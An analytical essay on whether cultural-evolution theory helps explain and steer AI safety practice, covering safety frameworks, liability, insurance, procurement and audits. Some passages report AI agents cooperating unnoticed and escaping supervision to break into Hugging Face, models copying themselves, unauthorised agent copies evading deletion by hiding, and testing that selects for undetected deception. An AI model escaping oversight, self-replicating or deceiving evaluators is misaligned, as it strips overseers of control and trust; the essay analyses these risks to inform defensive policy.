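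Campbell's account is more useful for explaining when foresight will fail. Selection in thought is only as good as the standard people use to select, and people acquire good standards by being corrected. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) mentions fishermen who imagine how a hook of a certain size and shape will work before they make it. They can imagine this well because they have seen many fish caught and many get away. Nobody has had comparable practice with an AI system that does research better than any human. If Campbell was right, companies should be good at anticipating variations on familiar failures, such as a leaked password, and much worse at anticipating new kinds of failure. OpenAI's failure to notice that its agents were cooperating fits this pattern.

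### When copies change in the same direction

Claidière and colleagues work within a Darwinian tradition but think researchers have made selection too central. They describe four frameworks, each a special case of the one before. The widest is population thinking, which treats culture as a collection of varied items whose frequencies change. A population is also evolutionary if its earlier frequencies largely explain its later ones. Some evolutionary populations change by selection, and some of those change by selection among accurate copies, as genes do.

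They argue that most culture doesn't fit the two narrowest frameworks, because people seldom aim to copy exactly. A child learning to tie her shoes does, but an experienced cook trying a new recipe adapts it to his own taste from the start. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, adds that people also pass on culture through argument, communication and trust in particular sources, none of which has to produce faithful copies. When people alter what they learn in similar ways, their versions converge on certain forms, which Claidière and colleagues call attractors. For example, most students copying a lecturer's notes will correct a spelling mistake, so the correct spelling is an attractor.

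To show that selection is a special case, they use a table of how much each variant adds to itself and to its rivals in the next round. In one example, English speakers borrow the Latin word "data". Each use of the Latin-sounding pronunciation leads to five more like it and four of a more English-sounding one. Each use of the English-sounding pronunciation also leads to five more like it, but to only 0.1 of the Latin-sounding one. After 40 rounds, the Latin-sounding pronunciation makes up 14 per cent of uses.

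Counting all its effects, each Latin-sounding use prompts nine later uses, compared with 5.1 for its rival. The more influential pronunciation becomes the rare one, because so many of the people who learn from it say something else. If two variants reproduce themselves equally well, as these do, the ratio between them eventually settles at

√(conversions towards the first / conversions away from it)

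which here is √(0.1/4), or 0.16 to 1.

Frontier safety frameworks may have spread like this. Companies learned from Anthropic's framework, the strictest by Stelling and colleagues' scoring, but most published something vaguer. Suppose a strict framework prompts loose imitations nine times as often as a loose one prompts strict imitations, and each prompts its own kind equally often. The share of strict frameworks then settles at a quarter, even though each strict framework prompts more imitations than a loose one. This happens without any company losing business for being strict.

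The idea of attraction explains little by itself. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* notes that Claidière and colleagues define it to cover every instance of cultural change, which makes it an extreme example of the broad sense. They accept part of this criticism in advance, since they regard attraction as a description of what needs explaining and say that particular factors have to explain it. For safety frameworks, those factors might be lawyers who avoid specific promises and managers who want to keep their discretion. Once we know them, it isn't obvious that we still need the word "attractor". The model adds the arithmetic, which shows how a modest bias in rewriting can outweigh a large advantage in influence.

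### Does the broad sense add anything?

In *Does Culture Evolve?* (1999), Lewontin himself rejected applying evolutionary theory to culture. He and the historian Joseph Fracchia argued that such theories rest on crude ideas of how people acquire a culture, and that it is unclear what calling history "evolution" achieves. They also objected that models in which individuals pass traits to each other leave out power. A model of who copied whom would miss the government's part in the White House accord, for example.

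The sociologist W. G. Runciman replied in *Culture does evolve* that evolutionary theory can combine accounts of particular events with general explanations, for cultures as well as for species. A biologist can tell the unique history of the finches on one island and still use a theory that applies to all finches. This fairly answers the claim that history and evolution exclude each other, but it doesn't show that evolutionary theory improves on the histories we already have. Power is also less of an obstacle than Fracchia and Lewontin suggested, since Richerson and colleagues' weighted-vote model includes it. But that model came from political science and economic history, which gives some support to the suspicion that evolutionary theory wasn't providing the explanation.

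Tim Lewens, a philosopher of science, takes a position between these. Houkes (2012), in *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, quotes him as saying that population thinking, not natural selection, is central to Boyd and Richerson's explanations. Boyd and Richerson start with people who have certain psychological tendencies and work out what happens when many such people interact. Houkes gives the Bass equation, which separates copying from outside influence, as an example of a model that does this without selection. On Lewens's view, the replies give up very little, because the theory never depended mainly on selection.

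Population thinking then has to add something to what people who study organisations already know. The philosopher Elliott Sober asked whether social scientists are already good at it intuitively, in which case precise models wouldn't change their explanations. Houkes turns this into a test of whether a model corrects or improves on what a discipline already has. He thinks Henrich's model of how technologies spread does poorly on this test. It explains why adoption is slow, then fast, then slow again, but researchers in marketing and forecasting already had several models of that curve, and the available data are rarely enough to distinguish between the models.

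Henrich's model of how skills accumulate, which Zhong and colleagues adapted to AI, does better. In the model, a small population has fewer exceptional learners, which explains how the people of Tasmania could have lost complicated tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia. Other researchers dispute both the model's assumptions and its fit with the evidence, but it gave archaeologists a new explanation. Houkes doesn't accept that selection is dispensable, and thinks the theory could explain more if its supporters also modelled selection among cultural items.

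Nettle offers a rougher measure of usefulness in an essay in *Hanging on to the Edges*. He observes that after about forty years of these ideas, journals of sociology, politics and history still aren't full of calculations of cultural fitness, while journals of evolutionary biology are full of calculations of genetic fitness. Social scientists may be slow to adopt a good method, but that possibility is weak support for a theory that is supposed to guide urgent decisions.

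Boudry and Friederich think evolutionary explanation becomes less useful as people take more control. Cocker spaniels have floppy ears because breeders like them, and it adds nothing to say that the dogs' genes manipulate breeders by making puppies irresistible. With culture, it helps to think of beliefs or habits as competing for followers when people copy them without reflection, as with superstitions and fads. Once people deliberately manage a tradition, their intentions and institutions explain more. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this shift the "de-Darwinizing" of culture.

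They apply the same reasoning to AI systems. Engineers decided what to build and release, so GPT-5 didn't come from GPT-4 competing with other models and copying itself with small variations. Those engineers don't fully understand their models, but livestock breeders also selected deliberately long before anyone knew about DNA. But control doesn't guarantee safety, since an army could fully control which AI systems it copies and select them for lethality.

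Boudry returned to the subject in May 2026 in the Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. He compares this view with a newer paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without human control. Boudry thinks the ecosystem scenarios are further off than the three suggest. Two months later, OpenAI's agents escaped supervision and broke into Hugging Face, but to go feral, AI systems would also have to copy themselves without supervision.

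Boudry and Friederich's argument has a gap when several people steer AI development at once. Each of six AI companies may plan carefully and still help to produce an outcome that none of them planned. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that market competition can produce such outcomes. Studying one company's intentions won't reveal them, whereas population thinking is designed to work out the combined effect of many separate decisions. Game theory does this too, so the broad sense of evolution has to explain something beyond incentives, such as how habits persist, how copies change and what people learn from whom.

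### Steering, learning and anticipation

The replies differ in how much they depend on selection, and a single reply can work in more than one way. The table classifies some typical changes twice, first counting companies and then counting the options inside a company.

| Change | Among companies | Inside a company |
|---|---|---|
| A government buys only from developers with strong safeguards, and they grow | Selection | None needed |
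| A law requires every developer to run the same tests | Each company changes | Little selection, since managers have few options |
| A company rewrites its rules after an incident | One company changes | Selection among proposed rules |
| A company sets a threshold for a danger nobody has seen | One company changes | Selection among imagined outcomes |

Steering can be evolution in the narrow sense. A government that favours careful suppliers is acting like a breeder, and its choices appear in the first term of Price's equation. But this kind of steering is slower. If government contracts reversed the growth factors of the four developers, selection would add 0.35 points per round, and a round lasts as long as it takes for growth to shift market share. A law that adds a point to every company's practices has nearly three times the effect, and has it as soon as the companies comply. The dilemma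 therefore holds for the fastest steering, which is fast because it doesn't need selection among companies.

**Learning** from an incident rarely involves selection among companies. OpenAI had the same owners and mostly the same staff before and after it changed its rules. Inside the company, though, learning can closely resemble evolution. March's model, in which employees and the official code learn from each other, amounts to payoff-biased imitation in a population of employees, with rounds as short as the time between meetings. The broad sense explains why a company full of intelligent people can keep an outdated belief, which an analysis of the company's incentives would probably miss.

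**Anticipation** is the furthest from the narrow sense, since a response that comes before the harm can't result from some companies suffering it and others escaping. It counts as evolutionary only through Campbell's selection in thought. Anyone who defends it on that basis should also accept his warning that foresight depends on standards that earlier experience has corrected. A company that sets its first threshold for a new danger is guessing, and shouldn't expect that threshold to be right.

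### Which deliberate changes last?

The broad sense of evolution would be worth keeping if it predicted something that ordinary policy analysis doesn't. Whether it predicts which deliberate changes will last is a better test than whether it predicts how quickly people make decisions, because politics and management explain that speed well enough. Adopting a practice may take one meeting, but variation, copying and selection have years to act on it afterwards, as the company has to teach it to new staff, keep it up while rivals do without it, and rewrite it in each new version of its policy.

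Researchers have to predict which practices will survive before they see the outcome. If survival is the only evidence that a practice was fit, saying that the fittest practices survived explains nothing. For each practice, researchers would need to record in advance how many weeks it delays a release, how many other companies follow it, whether a law requires it, and how new employees learn it. A year later, outside evaluators could check which practices were still working, not just still on paper.

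They could then score the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability that a practice survives and *o* is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If seven practices out of ten survive, someone who gave each a 70 per cent chance scores 0.21. An analyst who considers only incentives and legal penalties might score 0.15. The evolutionary account would have to beat 0.15, because a score between 0.15 and 0.21 would only show that its forecasts reflected the incentives too.

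The changes to Anthropic's policy don't favor evolutionary race models over ordinary economics, because both predict that a company will give up a promise to pause before it gives up less burdensome safeguards.

The approaches disagree more clearly when incentives stay the same and transmission changes. Suppose a company replaces most of the team that tests its models, and the new team has only the written instructions. If only incentives matter, the tests should stay as good as before. If the tests depend on routines that people learn from colleagues, as Nelson and Winter's theory implies, the company will probably keep publishing results while the tests become less thorough. The Regents Academy had a similar problem after its principal left, though ordinary political analysis explains its closure better.

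Researchers could also compare how companies change a strict framework when they copy it. If frameworks have an attractor, companies should weaken the same clauses whatever their legal position, whereas if incentives explain everything, companies under different laws should weaken different clauses. Applying Stelling and colleagues' 65 criteria to successive versions of twelve frameworks would provide 780 items to compare, but they wouldn't all be independent evidence, because one decision by a company's lawyers can alter dozens of clauses at once.

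The crude evolutionary prediction that competition erodes safety has already failed in other industries. Boudry and Friederich recall that early critics of nuclear power expected competition between providers to lower safety standards, whereas the standards became stricter over the decades. Flying also became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers care about crashes and regulators investigate them. Pan Am is even a case of selection in the narrow sense. The 1988 bombing of one of its planes over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. To make a useful prediction, we therefore have to specify what customers, regulators and courts reward, rather than assume that competition always favours carelessness.

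The small number of AI developers limits what anyone can test. In the Moran process, a 10 per cent disadvantage lowers a practice's chance of spreading from one firm to all six only from 16.7 to 12.6 per cent. To tell these rates apart, a researcher would have to follow about 600 independent practices (at the usual 5 per cent significance level and with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference), and the industry will never have that many. Weak selection on safety practices is therefore untestable in this industry, and policy-makers should give little weight to claims about it.

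Strong selection is much easier to test. Suppose researchers track twenty safety practices that no law requires. If the practices that delay releases by months disappear no more often than the practices that take a day, competition has much less influence than the evolutionary account assumes.

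## Which interventions does an evolutionary account recommend, and how soon can they work?

If companies gain by dropping a safeguard, persuading one of them to keep it may only help its rivals. Evolutionary writers therefore tend to recommend changing what competition rewards. A government could tax careless conduct or buy only from careful suppliers, so that companies would still compete but would no longer fall behind by being cautious.

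Hendrycks applies this idea to AI systems themselves. He wants developers to design better training objectives, which determine what a model is rewarded for during training. He also proposes giving AI systems something like a conscience, which would stop them from carrying out harmful plans, and setting up institutions to restrain them, including human regulators and coalitions of AI systems that keep any one system from dominating. He thinks all these measures have flaws, so developers should combine several.

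Rewards can also backfire. Hendrycks retells a story about colonial Delhi, where British officials paid for dead cobras until they found that people were breeding them. When the payments stopped, the breeders released their snakes. Similarly, if a government rewards AI developers for passing a safety test, some may train their models to pass that test and little else.

Kulveit and colleagues want to preserve human influence over the economy, culture and the state. They suggest measuring how much control AI already has over each, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing revenue from AI to support human participation. They also propose faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates that faithfully argue for the people they represent.

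Waring and colleagues want climate policy to reverse selection for fossil fuel use, through market regulation for companies and treaties for nations. Their examples include carbon taxes, bans on extraction and climate clubs, in which member countries cut emissions and penalise imports from countries that don't. They admit that these measures are often the same as traditional policies, but say that evolutionary analysis adds an integrated theory and a set of metrics. Economists recommended carbon taxes without evolutionary analysis, so its contribution here is modest.

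### Where evolutionists have an advantage

Richerson and colleagues make a broader concession when they compare their field with evolutionary medicine, whose supporters have struggled to convince doctors that it is useful. Knowing why humans evolved a fever response doesn't tell a doctor which drug to prescribe. Likewise, they say, anyone who wants to persuade a sceptical audience would do better to study rhetoric than evolution.

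Richerson and colleagues think evolutionists have an advantage where population dynamics matter. During the Covid-19 pandemic, biologists who knew how the virus worked developed vaccines, while epidemiologists modelled how it would spread and change. Richerson and colleagues suggest treating applied cultural evolution as a branch of epidemiology, whose models are suited to delays, overshoots, sensitivity to starting conditions, and cases where two populations keep adapting to each other.

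By this standard, a recommendation is distinctively evolutionary if it depends on what a population will do over several rounds of copying. A recommendation to fine careless companies doesn't qualify, but advice on how to fine them so that their competitors copy the right practice might.

### Controlling how AI systems reproduce

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make the most distinctive proposals, in an April 2026 paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They want people to keep deciding which AI systems reproduce (their breeder scenarios) instead of leaving this to an open environment (their ecosystem scenarios). According to the abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, they want to restrict replication, treat variants of a model as genetic material, and change selection pressures so that they no longer favor deception.

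The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists more specific measures. A person would have to approve before an AI system could deploy or host itself. Reviewers would check where adapters (small add-on files that change a model's behaviour) and merges (several models combined into one) came from. Developers would routinely test for deception. The list also includes licensing, staged releases and audits, which people recommend for many other reasons.

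Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. They would ask five questions about an AI system:

1. Can it create new copies of itself?
2. Do its prompts, memories or tools persist in later versions?
3. Can these change, for instance because the system rewrites them?
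4. Does anything, such as profit or escaping detection, favour some variants over others?
5. Can it reach the outside world, for instance through a browser or rented computers?

Another proposal would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records. If a bank discovered that one of its agents had learned to hide failed payments, it could use these records to find the other agents that had inherited the same memory file and withdraw them all.

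*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, argues that control over AI reproduction has to be complete, because imperfect control selects most strongly for whatever helps a system escape it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

Suppose a million agents are copying themselves without permission, and one of them is good at hiding. In each round, a security team deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones, and the survivors all multiply at the same rate. The ratio of hidden to ordinary copies rises fifty-fold per round, so hidden copies outnumber ordinary ones after four rounds. If the team deleted only 90 per cent of the ordinary copies, this would take nine rounds.

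More thorough deletion therefore selects faster for hiding, but that is no reason to be less thorough. If the team had acted when there were only a thousand copies, the chance that any of them could hide would have been about one in a thousand. The practical advice is to act while there are still few unauthorised copies.

A developer can restrict its own agents within weeks, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. Complete control is unrealistic for models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies. Boudry notes in Quillette that, after centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox.

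In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) respond to Boudry's doubts about how close the danger is by citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this copying didn't result from evolution, and that any estimate of when the danger will arrive is uncertain. They still want regulation immediately, and appeal to the precautionary principle that uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm.

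They go further where society might collapse, and say the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome experts consider possible. This stronger rule doesn't help a government choose between interventions, because almost any restriction might prevent some catastrophe. The original principle is more useful because it takes cost into account. For example, it supports banning agents from renting their own servers, since few legitimate products need agents that can do this.

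Müller and colleagues also argue that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because developers judge complex systems by their behaviour and may miss rare failures. If a model passes all 10,000 tests, its true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000 (the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval). At that rate, a model used ten million times a day would fail about 3,000 times daily.

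Testing can select for deception. A developer who discards every model caught deceiving, and builds on the rest, may keep the models that deceive without getting caught. As a precaution, the developer can reserve some tests for measurement and never use their results to choose between models. A sudden gap between results on the reserved tests and results on the other tests would be a warning.

### Liability

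Legal liability makes developers pay for harm they cause, but victims or public authorities have to sue, and courts have to decide who was responsible. Liability favours safeguards against harms that people can trace to a particular company.

Companies may respond to a lawsuit long before a court rules on it. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. OpenAI introduced parental controls 34 days later, though it also faced bad publicity and questions from regulators.

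Liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and lowers the annual chance of an accident from 2 to 1 per cent. It pays for itself only if an accident would cost the company more than $5 billion. A company worth $3 billion would go bankrupt before losing that much, so it has too little reason to buy the safeguard, however much harm the accident would do. This argument comes from economics and doesn't require a theory of evolution.

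Evolutionary theory adds a different problem, which is that managers may copy careless rivals even when carelessness loses money on average. Suppose careless developers save $10 million a year but have a 2 per cent annual chance of losing a $1 billion lawsuit. Their expected loss from lawsuits is $20 million a year, so a manager who did the calculation would choose to be careful. But a manager who copies whichever company did better last year will usually copy a careless one, because 98 per cent of careless companies lose no lawsuit in a given year. Even after ten years, about 82 per cent would not have lost one.

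### Insurance

Insurance can correct this by turning a rare loss into a regular payment. If each careless developer had to pay a $20 million premium every year, it would do $10 million worse annually than a careful one, and its rivals could see that carelessness was less profitable. The expected cost is the same as before, so the switch to regular payments matters only if companies learn by imitation. Economists usually recommend compulsory insurance for other reasons, such as making sure victims get paid.

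There is some evidence that insurance makes workplaces safer. Under workers' compensation in the United States, employers insure against injuries to their staff, and larger firms with worse records generally pay higher premiums. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1989 that, without this system, the country's rate of fatal accidents at work would be as much as a third higher.

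However, insurers usually adjust those premiums slowly. American insurers typically look at three years of claims and leave out the most recent year. An accident might therefore not affect an AI developer's premium for more than a year, or about three doublings of METR's time horizon.

Insurers can respond faster if they inspect precautions instead of waiting for claims. In 1835 Zachariah Allen, who owned a textile mill in Rhode Island, couldn't get a lower premium for his fire precautions, so he and other mill owners set up their own insurance company, which inspected mills and accepted only the safer ones. Careful AI developers could do something similar, though they would first need to agree on which precautions work, without a record of past catastrophes to learn from.

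Insurers can also refuse to cover a risk. In January 2026, new standard wording let American insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. An exclusion takes effect as soon as a policy is renewed, but the company still faces a rare, large loss. Exclusions would make developers more careful mainly if customers or governments refused to deal with companies that had no cover for AI harm.

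### Procurement

Governments and large companies can favour careful developers by buying from them. Unlike a fine, a purchase gives them more money to grow. But buyers can reward only what they can check, and a buyer that wants fewer restrictions on a model will select against safeguards.

Suppose that careful developers hold half the market, and that in private sales a careless developer wins *r* times as much business as a careful one of the same size. If a government reserves a share *g* of all sales for careful developers, they keep their half of the market when

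*g* = (*r* − 1) / (2*r*)

The government has to reserve 4.5 per cent of sales when *r* = 1.1, 17 per cent when *r* = 1.5, and a third when *r* = 3. No government is likely to buy a third of everything AI developers sell, so procurement can protect a few weeks of testing more easily than it can protect a promise to pause for a year.

Harré distinguishes selection among firms from selection among the AI agents inside each firm, and government procurement may affect only the first. A supplier could meet a government's safety requirements while its sales department kept copying whichever agents closed the most deals, including those that misled customers. Buyers would need to ask how a supplier chooses its agents as well as what its policies are.

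Purchasing rules can change quickly when officials already know what they want. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The agencies had until March 2026, less than eight months later, to update their purchasing policies. This example doesn't show that the conditions improved any model.

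Procurement takes much longer if a government has to create the standard and train people to check it. The US Defense Department announced a scheme for certifying its contractors' cybersecurity in 2019 but did not start including it in contracts until November 2025.

### Required audits

An audit can reward careful companies only if the auditor is willing to fail careless ones. Auditors compete too, and when clients choose their own auditor, lenient auditors have an advantage. They can gain market share even if no auditor takes a bribe or lowers its standards. Suppose strict and lenient auditors start with half the clients each. If the strict auditors fail a fifth of their clients every year, and those clients switch to lenient auditors, the strict auditors have 16 per cent of the market after five years.

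An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows that changing how auditors get work and pay can change their behaviour. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. For a randomly selected group of factories, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan arranged for auditors to be assigned at random and paid from a central fund, with other inspectors rechecking some of their measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports that these auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the pollution limit. The factories also reduced their pollution, and both changes happened within the two-year experiment.

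AI developers mostly choose their own assessors, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly. The signatories of the White House accord could change this without a new law by paying into a common fund and letting an independent body assign the auditors. Inspectors know less about measuring an AI model's safety than about measuring chimney smoke, so the improvement might be smaller than in Gujarat.

### What could work within two years?

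The table shows which interventions could affect companies before dangerous capabilities arrive, assuming those are two years away. The lead times are rough estimates, based where possible on the cases above. Each runs from a decision to act until the intervention affects companies, which may be well before it makes anyone safer.

| Intervention | How it changes selection | Estimated lead time | Do non-evolutionary analysts recommend it? |
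|---|---|---|---|
| Developers restrict self-copying by their own agents | Unauthorised copies leave no successors | Weeks | Yes, as ordinary security |
| Lineage records for agents and models | People can withdraw all the descendants of a faulty system | Months for one developer | Partly, for tracing faults |
| Lawsuits under existing law | Careless developers pay for traceable harm | Weeks for a first response, years for a judgment | Yes |
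| Compulsory insurance | Carelessness has a visible cost every year | 2 to 5 years, including legislation | Yes, mainly for other reasons |
| Procurement with an existing standard | Careful suppliers win more sales | 6 to 12 months | Yes |
| Procurement with a new standard | The same | 3 to 6 years | Yes |
| Independently assigned auditors | Strict auditors keep their clients | 1 to 2 years if companies agree | Yes |
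| Taxes or treaties that penalise careless conduct | Caution becomes cheaper than carelessness | 2 to 10 years | Yes |
| Kulveit and colleagues' democratic reforms | Citizens keep more influence as AI spreads | Many years | Yes |

Almost all the policies in the table could be proposed without evolutionary theory. The most distinctive recommendations concern AI systems that can copy themselves: limiting unauthorised copying while there are few copies, keeping records of which copies descend from which, and keeping some deception tests out of model selection. Security engineers might recommend some of these too, but evolutionary theory explains why delay is dangerous and why a control that catches most copies may stop working.

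For companies, the theory mostly affects the design of familiar policies. It gives a reason to prefer regular premiums over rare penalties, and to check whether auditors are under pressure to be lenient. Liability, procurement, licensing and carbon taxes are compatible with the theory, but the case for them doesn't depend on it.

On a two-year timeline, new certification schemes, treaties and insurance premiums based on past claims would probably come too late. They could still help against gradual disempowerment, which can proceed only as fast as firms and governments hand over decisions. Governments that fear an earlier danger could begin by enforcing existing law and changing what they buy. Developers can restrict what their own agents can copy without waiting for governments to act.
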